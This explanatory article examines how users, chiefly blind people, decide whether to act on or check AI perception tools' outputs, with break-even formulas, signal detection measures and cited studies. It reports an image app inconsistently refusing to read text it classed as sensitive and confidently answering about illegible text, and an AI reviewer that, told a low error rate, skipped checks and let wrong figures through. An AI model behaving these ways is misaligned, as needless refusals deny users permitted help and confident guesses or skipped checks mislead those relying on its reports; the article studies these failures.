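# Judging when to act on an AI perception tool's output and when to check it

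## What perception tools report, how they err and what good reliance means

An AI perception tool reports what is in images or video, as a label, description, answer or warning. Examples include phone apps that read packaging aloud to blind people and car systems that sound an alarm when someone steps into the road. Their output is often right, but wrong output is usually worded just as fluently, so the user has to decide each time whether to act on it or check it first. Much of the recent evidence about that decision comes from blind and low-vision people, who use these tools daily and often cannot compare the output with the scene.

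Suppose a blind woman has two boxes of tablets. They hold the same drug from the same maker in cartons of the same size, but one is the 100 mg strength and the other is the 200 mg. She photographs one box, asks her phone which strength it is, and hears "This is the 200 mg box." Whether she should take a tablet based on that answer depends on how the phone produced it, and she can observe almost none of that process.

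### From the camera to the spoken answer

The first source of error is the photo. The corner of the carton that shows the strength may be outside the frame, glare may cover the digits, or the other box may also be in view. Round and shiny packs are a known problem. A respondent in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how blind and low-vision people use these apps on products, complained that the app would not read all the instructions on "rounded bottles like eye drop bottles".

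Software then turns the pixels into an answer. In some designs, a text recogniser converts the print into characters, and a second program searches them for what the user wants. A multimodal model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can do both at once, and most current image-description apps run on one. Finally, a synthetic voice reads the answer aloud, and "fifteen" and "fifty" may still sound alike.

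In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) examined which step of a phone app causes it to miss medicines. The app photographs a prescription, and a text recogniser returns the characters with a quality score. If the score is too low, the app asks for a new photo. Otherwise, a small language model picks out drug names, doses and durations, and a set of fixed rules deletes any drug that the recognised text does not support. The remaining drugs appear as cards that the user can turn into reminders. Jayaraman ran 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions through the app, and the first version found six of the 76 medicines.

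The app lost typed and handwritten medicines at different stages. On typed prescriptions it missed 25 medicines, 22 of them because the model had legible text but picked out the wrong part, such as the clinic's name or the word "Cap." On handwritten prescriptions it missed all 45. The quality check rejected the photographs containing 30 of them, the recogniser never produced the names of another 13, and only two reached the model in readable form. Much of the handwriting loss came from a fault in how the software cut out each line of text. It used an upright rectangle, so a sloping line came out as a tall strip of mostly blank paper, and the recogniser might return nothing. The quality check did not reliably catch this. It passed 11 of the 15 photographs in which the software had found no prescription line, because its score averages over every character on the page and one garbled drug name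 barely changes it.

Five days after the first round, Jayaraman replaced most of the app with a version built around a larger multimodal model. It found 67% of the medicines, including every typed one, but took about a minute per photograph, up from 12 seconds. The tests used one phone and one person's handwriting, and Jayaraman chose the improvements after looking at the same photographs, so the percentages are weak evidence about prescription readers in general. But users of other readers can also have trouble telling why a medicine is missing, because a bad crop, a strict quality check and a model error can all produce the same missing card.

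### Kinds of tool

The simplest perception tool is an object recogniser, which takes one picture and returns a short label such as "tin of tomatoes" or "banknote, twenty". The user can do little with the label except believe it or try again. A person identifier compares a face in view with stored faces and returns a name. It can go wrong by giving a stranger a friend's name or by failing to name a friend.

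The woman with the tablets is using an image describer that takes questions. Be My AI, Seeing AI and Envision are familiar examples. The user gets a description and can then ask for more, which makes the tool far more useful but also gives it more chances to be wrong. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people kept a diary for two weeks while using an app of this type, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. The opening descriptions were nearly always free of false content, but 22% of the answers to follow-up questions contained some. People tend to ask follow-up questions about the things that matter to them, such as a dose, a cooking time or whether there is mould on the cheese.

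A detector in a car, by contrast, works without being asked. It scans the road continuously for pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings, and reports by warning the driver or braking. A driver who hears no warning may assume the road is clear, so silence is also a report. Unlike the blind user of a describer, the driver can look at the road, but may have only a second or two to do so.

### Misreading, invention, omission and abstention

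A perception tool can fail its user in four ways: it can misread something that is there, invent something that is not, leave out something important, or decline to answer. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give examples of the first three from multimodal models: reading "8mg" as "6mg", describing a family picture in an empty frame, and describing a medicine without mentioning its warning label. Researchers often call both of the first two errors hallucinations, without distinguishing them.

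For the user, though, these errors differ in how easy they are to notice. Inventions are sometimes odd enough to notice. A misread number seldom is, because 100 mg and 200 mg are both ordinary tablet strengths, and the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded a confusion between these two. Users can notice an omission only if they already know that something should be there. The woman would notice if the answer left out the medicine's strength, because she knows the box states it, but she may not know that this box also carries a warning about driving.

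Jayaraman ranks an invented drug as the prescription reader's worst failure, followed by a wrong detail on a real drug, then an omission. Jayaraman's reasoning is that a missing card still leaves the user with the prescription, while a plausible wrong card may become a reminder. The app follows this ranking. Without the quality check or the deletion rules, the first version produced 45 cards naming something that was not on the prescription, and adding both reduced that to one. Jayaraman states that the ranking is a design choice. It assumes the user can read the prescription. For someone who cannot, an omitted warning may be as bad as an invented drug, because they cannot check the paper themselves.

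A tool abstains when it declines to answer because its evidence is too weak. Abstention is the only unsatisfactory result that can also be the best one available. If glare covers the digits, the tool should tell the woman, "I can't make out the strength." But a refusal does not always mean weak evidence. In the diary study, most refusals to read text occurred because the model classed the content as sensitive, and it did so inconsistently. It read out one participant's letter in full, including salary payments, but refused to read similar correspondence for another. When text really was illegible, the model tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. Users therefore could not reliably judge the quality of a photo by whether the model answered.

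### What it means to rely on a tool appropriately

The user decides whether to rely on a tool using a mental model, meaning her working beliefs about what the tool can do, when it fails and what to do then. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) traces much bad reliance on AI to the difficulty of forming an accurate mental model. A useful one includes some failure conditions, which are circumstances, such as low light or a partly hidden object, in which the tool's error rate rises. It might also include some idea of how well the tool's confidence predicts its accuracy. Internal confidence is a number computed from the probabilities the AI model assigns to its own output, while stated confidence is the certainty the model expresses when asked. Either helps only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of outputs given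 80% confidence are right.

The idea that trust, too, should match a system's capability comes from research on autopilots and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still relies on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is how the person then behaves. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability can lead to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

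Lee and See add that trust should have good resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and that it should be specific to the function and the moment. With the tablets, the woman might reasonably trust the app to tell a carton from a tin, trust it less to read a strength in small print, and trust it less still at dusk. Someone who gives every answer "about 80%" trust because the app is right about 80% of the time has matched trust to capability overall, but has no basis for deciding which answers to check.

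Later research has moved from studying trust, an attitude, to studying reliance, a behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting or checking those that are wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure it and found that accepting wrong advice is usually called over-reliance and rejecting right advice is usually called under-reliance. There are four possible outcomes for each output, because it can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it.

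### Two users and a hundred labels

In an invented example, a tool produces 100 labels, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. User A accepts 76 of the right labels and 10 of the wrong ones. User B, who is warier, accepts 60 right labels and 8 wrong ones.

| | Label is right (80) | Label is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | Appropriate: A 76, B 60 | Over-reliance: A 10, B 8 |
| User rejects or checks it | Under-reliance: A 4, B 20 | Appropriate: A 10, B 12 |

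A makes the right decision on 86 of the 100 labels, compared with 72 for B. B accepts slightly fewer wrong labels, 8 against A's 10, but does so by rejecting more labels of every kind. A rejects 14 labels, of which 10 are wrong, while B rejects 32, of which 20 are right. The labels B accepts are no more reliable than A's, since 60 of B's 68 are right and 76 of A's 86, which is 88% in both cases.

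Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of studying how people pick faint signals out of noise, can separate the two things mixed up here. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to how people spot wrong AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, follow them and call the share of right outputs a person accepts the hit rate, and the share of wrong outputs accepted the false-alarm rate. For A, the hit rate is 76/80 = 95% and the false-alarm rate is 10/20 = 50%. For B, the rates are 75% and 40%.

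The theory pictures the user as getting some impression of how sound each label is. Right labels give a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The user sets a cut-off and accepts whatever lands above it. Moving the cut-off makes the user stricter or more lenient, and both acceptance rates then fall or rise together. It does nothing to pull the curves apart. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′:

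d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For A, d′ is 1.64 − 0, or about 1.6. For B, it is 0.67 − (−0.25), or about 0.9. A person who accepted right and wrong labels equally often would score 0, however many they accepted.

A second number, the response bias c, measures strictness. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Zero is neutral and negative values are lenient. A's c is about −0.8 and B's is about −0.2. So B is more suspicious than A and also worse at telling right from wrong, but these are separate facts. If A became strict enough to let through only 8 wrong labels, as B does, A would still accept about 73 of the right ones, compared with B's 60.

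A is not the better user in every setting. B rejects 18 more labels than A and avoids two more errors, or nine extra checks per error avoided. That is too much checking for sorting tins, but it may be worthwhile for tablets. Sensitivity is useful whatever the stakes, but how strict a user should be depends on them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes the same measures for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, treats over-reliance as a cut-off too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

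The measure d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which nobody can verify from two percentages. It is also unreliable on small samples, since a user who catches all of ten errors has a false-alarm rate of zero and therefore an infinite d′. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of accepted labels and 1 to the total that count is divided by. Each d′ also describes a person using a particular tool on a particular kind of label. The same user would score higher on absurd errors than on a 100 that should be a 200.

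Raees and Papangelis point out that the table cannot show whether someone accepted a right answer because they judged it well or because they already thought the same. About half of the experiments in their review therefore ask people for their own answer first and look at the cases where person and AI disagree. This improves on the table when people can see the picture, but it is less useful for people who cannot see it and may have no first answer to give. For them, the plain table is probably better.

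Experiments with people who can form their own view suggest that both problems, weak sensitivity and a badly placed cut-off, are common. Berger and colleagues pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4, with a strong lean towards rejecting advice. In the hotel-review task the AI was 87% accurate and people on their own were 51% accurate, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that people in that task would have done better by accepting more advice, even if they had become no better at judging it.

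Sensitivity can also improve. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answer was right from its confidence figure alone. Among those who saw undistorted figures, the hit rate rose from 72% to 90% over 50 rounds, while the false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 18%. A general shift towards trust or suspicion would have moved both rates in the same direction. But these participants learned after every round whether they had been right, and a blind person reading medicine boxes alone seldom finds out.

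### Trust scores and what they leave out

A questionnaire about trust can't replace this counting, because trust is only one influence on reliance. One participant in the diary study did gradually stop cross-checking the app as accurate answers accumulated. But Lee and See also list workload, lack of time, the effort of using the automation and people's confidence in their own abilities. Sometimes people have no alternative. A student interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of whom students turn to for answers, called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. The researchers found this pattern of low trust and heavy reliance across their participants.

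Low trust does not guarantee vigilance. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people monitored an automated system of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is only one experiment, and Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. Earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that a general propensity to trust does not predict how much people rely on AI assistance.

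*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, reports that scores on a three-question trust scale changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. But it concludes that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the action suits the risk.

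The diary study shows that trust ratings can be a poor guide to whether an app is accurate or whether people rely on it. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the app's information 3.76 out of 5 on average, although more than a fifth of its follow-up answers contained something false. They mostly gave low ratings when they had discovered an error, either by acting on the answer or by asking a sighted person. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould and the app said no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, he might well have given that answer an ordinary rating. The diary also never asked whether participants had acted on the answers, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based on the app alone. A participant could rate an answer 4 and still check it with a neighbour, or rate it 2 and act on it anyway.

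## Deciding how likely an error must be before checking is worth it

The woman with the two boxes of tablets could check the app's answer by photographing another side of the carton or asking a neighbour to read it. Either takes a few minutes and will usually confirm what she heard. Checking is worth the trouble only if the answer is likely enough to be wrong, and that threshold is much lower for tablets than for a can of soup.

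### The break-even error rate

Whether to check depends on four quantities. q is the probability that the output is wrong, and L is the extra loss from acting on a wrong output instead of catching the error first. C is the time or other resources a check takes, and s is the share of errors that the check catches. L and C are directly comparable if both are in minutes.

If she acts without checking, she loses q × L on average. If she checks first, she always pays C, and an error still gets past the check with probability q × (1 − s), so her average loss is C + q(1 − s)L. Checking is cheaper when

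C + q(1 − s)L < qL

which simplifies to

q × s × L > C

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Dividing both sides by sL gives the break-even error rate, C/(sL). If the tool errs more often than that, she should check.

Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches 90% of errors. If she opens peaches when she wanted soup, she loses perhaps 10 minutes, so the break-even error rate is 3/(0.9 × 10), or 33%. She should check cans only if the app gets more than a third of them wrong. If the loss L from a wrong medicine is 10,000 minutes, about a week, the break-even rate falls to 3/(0.9 × 10,000), or 0.033%, which is one error in 3,000. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded false content in 22% of follow-up answers. At that rate, a three-minute check is clearly worthwhile for the tablets but not for the can.

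This rule descends from Chow's (1970) rule for when a pattern recogniser should decline to give a label, set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, that means above 80%. The user's rule is the same as Chow's if the check catches every error (s = 1) and c = C/L. However, Chow's machine uses its own probabilities, which a phone user seldom hears.

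The woman may not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on. With the threshold at 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Similarly, she needs to know only whether the app misreads tablet strengths more than once in 3,000 times.

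### Unknown error rates, unpriced harms and the choice not to act

A rough guess at q is enough for the soup and the tablets because their thresholds are far from any plausible error rate, or at least from the one in the diary study. Cases with thresholds in between are more difficult. If misreading a cooking time would waste an hour of her time, the break-even rate is 5.6%, and the app's error rate could be above that on small print and below it on large print.

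Machines have this problem too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of object. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are in practice.

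Minutes are also a poor unit for some harms. The harm of an overdose can't be converted into minutes, and asking a neighbour to read a prescription means giving up some privacy as well as time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, calculates how serious an error would have to be to change the decision, and leaves readers to compare that threshold with their own stakes. One example comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on business consultants. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting finished a task in 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 without AI, but only 60.0% of them got it right, against 84.5%. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, so it saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to put right.

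The same method works for the phone user. With an error rate of 22%, a three-minute check that catches 90% of errors is worth it if an error would lose her more than about 15 minutes. She can be sure that taking the wrong tablet is worse than that without putting a figure on it. The exact L matters little here, because even at 1,000 minutes instead of 10,000, the break-even error rate for the medicine is only 0.33%.

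More seriously, the rule compares only two options, acting at once and checking first. The woman could also leave the tablet alone until a pharmacist can look at the box. Suppose that this wait is as bad for her as losing 30 minutes, that the app misreads strengths 5% of the time, and that she will wait if her check finds an error. If she acts at once, she loses 0.05L on average. If she checks, she loses 3 minutes, plus 0.005L for the errors she misses, plus 1.35 minutes for the times she finds an error and has to wait. Acting at once is then best if L is below about 97 minutes, and checking is best if L is between 97 and about 5,130 minutes. Above that, waiting is best, and she should not take the tablet on the strength of this check. If L is 10,000 minutes, for example, her average loss is 500 minutes from acting at once, 54 from checking and 30 from waiting.

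Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a general version of this for AI agents that act on stored information, such as a delivery address saved two months earlier. As the harm from acting on a false belief rises, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking to declining, even though the belief is no less certain. The middle stage disappears if the check is too burdensome. The last stage exists because the check is imperfect, so when the potential harm is large enough, even a reassuring result doesn't justify acting. In the tablet example, a check that caught 99% of errors would reduce the average loss from checking to about 9 minutes, and checking would again be better than waiting. Waiting would also become a worse choice for a drug where a missed dose is dangerous, because the harm would be far greater than a loss of 30 minutes.

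Wang and colleagues also stress that a check has value only if its result could change what happens next. If the woman will take the tablet whatever the neighbour says, or has already decided to wait for the pharmacist, she gains nothing by asking.

When the stakes are fixed, the choice between accepting, checking and rejecting an answer can depend on confidence. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system that has a quick confidence score for each answer and can also run a slow, reliable check. Under the best policy, the system accepts answers that score above one cut-off, rejects those that score below a lower one, and runs the slow check on the rest. This assumes that the score is calibrated, but calibration alone isn't enough. A score that gave every answer the tool's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose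 which answers to check.

### How long to check

The examples so far treat a check as a fixed package of three minutes. In practice she can shake the can for a few seconds or spend ten minutes with a carton, and Lijo's paper contains a model of how long she should go on. It borrows from the theory of naval search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

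where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find. If three minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, κ is 1.3 minutes, and another three minutes catches 90% of whatever is left.

Each further minute therefore finds less than the one before. The user should stop when another minute would save less than a minute's worth of loss, which happens at

V = κ × ln(qL/κ)

She should not check at all if qL is smaller than κ. For tablets, with L at 10,000 minutes, she should check for 9.7 minutes if the app is wrong 22% of the time, and still for 6.7 minutes if it is wrong 2.2% of the time. The recommended time depends on the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold improvement shortens it by the same three minutes. For the soup, a 22% error rate calls for 41 seconds of checking, so a brief check is worthwhile but a three-minute one is not.

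When she stops checking, the chance that an error remains is κ/L, or about one in 7,700 for the tablets, regardless of q. A person who checks as the model recommends therefore lets through the same share of errors with a poor tool as with a good one, though the better tool makes the work faster. Errors fall only once the tool is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

The model also gives the time lost to misplaced trust. If the app's error rate is 2.2% and a user believes it is 0.22%, she checks for three minutes less than she should and lets through ten times as many errors. The extra errors lose her 11.7 minutes on average, for a net loss of 8.7 minutes per box. A user who believes the rate is 22% checks for three minutes too long but saves 1.2 minutes by catching more errors, so she loses only 1.8. In general, a user who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses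 κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. For m = 10 that is 6.7κ, compared with 1.4κ for overestimating it by the same factor. Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction", which applies when the stakes justify substantial checking. With the soup, at a 22% error rate, a user who trusts the app completely and never checks loses only about 13 seconds per can.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Each output has at most one error that matters, checks raise no false alarms, and the user repairs every error she finds. She also decides in advance how long to check and uses all of that time, even after finding something. When Lijo tried other search curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust did not lead to longer checking or fewer errors in any of 12 comparisons. The search curve is probably the weakest assumption for a blind user. Proofreading a report for longer may well reveal a mistake,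 but a blind user who keeps photographing the same label with the same app may hear the same misreading every time.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, some with one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. Its instructions counted each look at the source documents as 3 minutes and an uncaught error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 4.5%. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually as the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it checked either nothing or everything. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10% or more it always checked every figure.

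The prediction about over-trust did better. The true error rate was 30%, and reviewers who were told this let no errors through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, reviewers checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the time values given in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped, as many reviewers noted that it was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewers were all one model following time values written into its prompt, so the result shows that over-trust can lose more time than it saves, but it is little evidence of what a person would do.

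### How many clean checks justify stopping

The reviewers in that experiment received an error rate, but a phone user has to estimate hers by checking outputs. When the stakes are high, this takes a very large number of checks. If the true error rate is q, the chance that k outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^k, which drops to 5% when k is about 3/q. So after checking about 3/q outputs and finding no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below q. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

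For the soup, with its threshold of 33%, eight or nine correct readings are enough. For the medicine, she would need about 9,000, which would take almost 25 years at one a day. Her check also misses a tenth of errors, so some of the readings she counts as correct will be wrong, and allowing for that raises the number to about 10,000.

The readings must also be of the same kind. A hundred cartons read correctly at a bright kitchen table don't show how well the tool reads a crumpled leaflet at dusk. An update as large as Jayaraman's rebuild of the prescription reader would make the earlier count useless.

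The method works well when the threshold is moderate. The AI that drafted the financial briefs for Lijo made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. The break-even rate was 4.5%, and about 67 error-free briefs are enough to show that the error rate is below that, so by 140 the review was no longer worth doing. A phone user can likewise establish that checking isn't worth it for tins and probably for bus numbers, but not for medicines, even if she notices no mistakes for months.

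### What blind users weigh

People do not usually do this arithmetic, but blind users describe weighing much the same things. In *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and the image describer Be My AI. They found that context, stakes, verifiability and believability shaped the decision to verify an answer.

Context is the area of life in which the answer will be used. Participants were more likely to check answers for medical, financial, professional or public use than for private use, where one said an error was "not the end of the world". The stakes can also vary within one context. On a food label, an allergen or expiry date is more worth checking than the heating time or the amount of seasoning. Context and stakes both correspond to L.

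Verifiability is how easily the user can check, so it affects both C and s. A sighted person can compare the description with the picture at a glance, but a blind person may have to find someone to ask. Even checking a chatbot's text against a website can be slow for a blind person if the buttons are badly labelled. Believability is how plausible the answer seems, and it takes the place of q.

These factors often conflict. Adnin and Das note that high stakes can make someone check an answer that sounds credible, and that someone may accept a slightly doubtful description because no sighted person is around. Both decisions fit the break-even rule, since a large L lowers the threshold and a large C raises it. The rule also suggests why similar people can behave very differently. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that tiny differences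 in the ability to catch errors can make a rational worker switch from checking an AI's output to accepting it unchecked. A blind person with slightly less dependable help may therefore stop checking altogether without being more gullible.

Believability is the weak point in this scheme. Judging an answer by it works when the user happens to know something relevant. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of 363 exchanges that 11 blind people recorded with Be My AI, one participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and heard "February 2024". She rejected the answer because she knew the salad couldn't be that old. But a detailed, confident answer is more believable whether or not it is right. Adnin and Das found that even participants who were sceptical of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions seemed "detailed enough". Be My AI had told one woman that her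 raincoat had a pattern of hearts and stars, when it had clouds and raindrops.

Participants' estimates of q varied widely. Two said ChatGPT's answers on general matters were 90% right, and one said 99.999%. Those estimates imply error rates of 10% and 0.001%, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.033% threshold for medicine. Someone who applied the 0.001% rate to tablet strengths would conclude that checking them was a waste of time. However, these participants said it was unsafe to rely fully on AI for medicines, so they evidently did not apply their estimates that literally.

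In *Say It My Way*, the wrong answers that participants accepted were mostly readings of complicated layouts, such as microwave panels and washing machine knobs. These readings were hard to verify, so participants trusted the tool. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a lukewarm dinner. But difficulty of checking (a high C) is a reason to skip a check only when the loss from an error would be small. It doesn't make the answer more likely to be right, and when the stakes are higher, it is a reason not to press the button.

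### Experiments on the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether making checking harder causes people to check less, which interviews cannot show. They ran five experiments with 731 online participants. Each participant had to choose the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

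When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, as one would expect if harder mazes are harder to check. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which they could check quickly because a wrong path went through a wall. The drawn path made no clear difference on easy mazes, where people could solve the puzzle themselves. It reduced over-reliance on the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but the researchers did not find the reduction they had also expected on medium mazes.

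The explanation helped only when it was easy to use. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the drawn path changed colour at the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was larger. The fourth experiment tested this with 114 people, who solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to get explanations, and they gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

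Together these results are good evidence that people respond to C and L in the direction the break-even rule requires. They do not show that people check at the right point, because the experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward without testing whether participants stopped when another check was no longer worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to decisions with serious consequences, since the most anyone could lose on a maze was 50 cents. The explanations were also unrealistically good, because a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. Finally, every participant could see the maze, so a coloured line could make checking almost effortless, but it would not help the woman with the tablets.

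## The conditions in which perception tools fail

The break-even rule uses an error rate, but a single figure for a whole app leaves out large differences between photos. The same app can be nearly always right about a tin on a well-lit table and wrong almost half the time about printed text. A user who knows which conditions raise the error rate can check the app's output in those conditions and skip the check in others.

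### Errors in two weeks of daily use

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the source of the 22% error rate above, shows how much that rate varies with the question. The researchers modelled their app on Seeing AI. A participant took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. The 20 participants made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in their own or other people's homes. The researchers compared the descriptions and answers with the photos.

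A description scored 3 points if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions got full marks. In the group's earlier diary study, an app with an older captioning model averaged 1.96 on a similar scale.

The app's answers to questions were much worse. Participants asked 626 questions, and for 77 of them, about one in eight, the photo did not contain enough evidence for a definite answer. Of the other 549, the app answered 56.6% correctly and another 6.4% correctly but incompletely. It gave an at least partly false answer to 22.2% and declined to answer 10.8%. In the remaining 4%, it did not address the question or had a technical fault.

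Text and graphics caused the most trouble. Participants asked 156 questions about them, and 34.6% got an answer containing something false, such as a wrong cooking time or address. The risk is higher for someone who has just heard an answer, because the 156 include questions that the app declined or failed to answer. Of the 118 answers it did give, 54 (46%) contained something false, although one wrong number in a long answer was enough to count. The woman with the tablets should therefore start from a figure nearer 46% than 22%. The app did better on visible features such as colour, answering 77% of those questions correctly.

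The gap between descriptions and answers exists partly because a one-sentence description only has to mention what is obvious, while a question is usually about a detail. The researchers also suspect that training rewards helpful-sounding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Despite the errors, participants gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated.

The app ran the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. The percentages are therefore probably too high for a good app in late 2026, though there is no way to tell from this study by how much. The participants were also experienced users of such apps and knew that the researchers would see their photos.

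Newer evidence from users is thinner. *It's trained by non-disabled people* surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools in March 2025. On a six-point scale, respondents rated the frequency of accurate captions that lacked critical information at 3.8, inaccurate captions at 3.2 and completely made-up captions at 2.7. This ranking may partly reflect what people can notice, because a missing lipstick shade is more obvious than a wrong one.

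### Photos taken by blind people

Many of these errors begin with the photo. Researchers have a large collection of real examples from VizWiz, an app that blind people used to send photos and questions to sighted helpers. Five crowdworkers judged the quality of each photo. The survey started with 23,431 VizWiz photos and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that most of the workers could describe. At least four of the five workers found no fault in 18% of these, and at least four found a fault in 38%. The proportion of faulty photos would have been higher if the survey had kept the worst ones, which most workers could not describe.

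Medicine packages are a particularly bad case. Davis and colleagues, cited in the same paper, examined 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages and found only 46% legible. Yet 39 of the 86 survey respondents said they would mostly or almost always use AI without human help to read a medication label.

To measure how bad photos affect current models, the researchers then ran four models on 1,859 of the photos, each showing a single product. They counted a caption as right only if it gave the correct product, brand and variety, so an omission could also make it wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 98.5% of the faultless photos right but only 74.9% of the faulty ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%. Two open models, Llama 3.2 and Molmo, fell from about 86% to 44% and 36%.

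For GPT-4.1, a faulty photo raised the error rate from 1.5% to 25%. With a break-even error rate of 5%, a check would be worthwhile for faulty photos but not for clean ones. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle bad photos better. But the test shows that a high score on clean photos is a poor guide to performance on the photos that blind people often take.

Nearly 60% of the faulty photos had more than one fault. GPT-4.1 was right on 89% of photos that were only rotated and 78% of those that were only blurred, but on 57% of those that were both. The models also had different weaknesses. Rotation alone reduced Molmo's accuracy to 35%, so a user who changes apps may have to relearn which faults matter.

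### What each condition hides

The table below covers the common conditions. The fourth column assumes a user with no useful sight, and a person with low vision may notice more. Most of the remedies are inferred from the cause of the problem and have not been tested.

| Condition | What the photo loses | What the tool tends to do | Can a blind user notice? | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Colour, fine detail, dim objects | Miss objects, or give a common answer such as "black" | Seldom, without light perception or a light detector | Turn on a lamp |
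| Glare | Everything under the bright patch | Skip or guess the covered words | Seldom, though a glossy surface is a clue | Turn off the flash, tilt the pack |
| Blur | Small print first, then large | Name the brand but guess the variety | Sometimes, if the hand or object moved | Brace the phone and retake |
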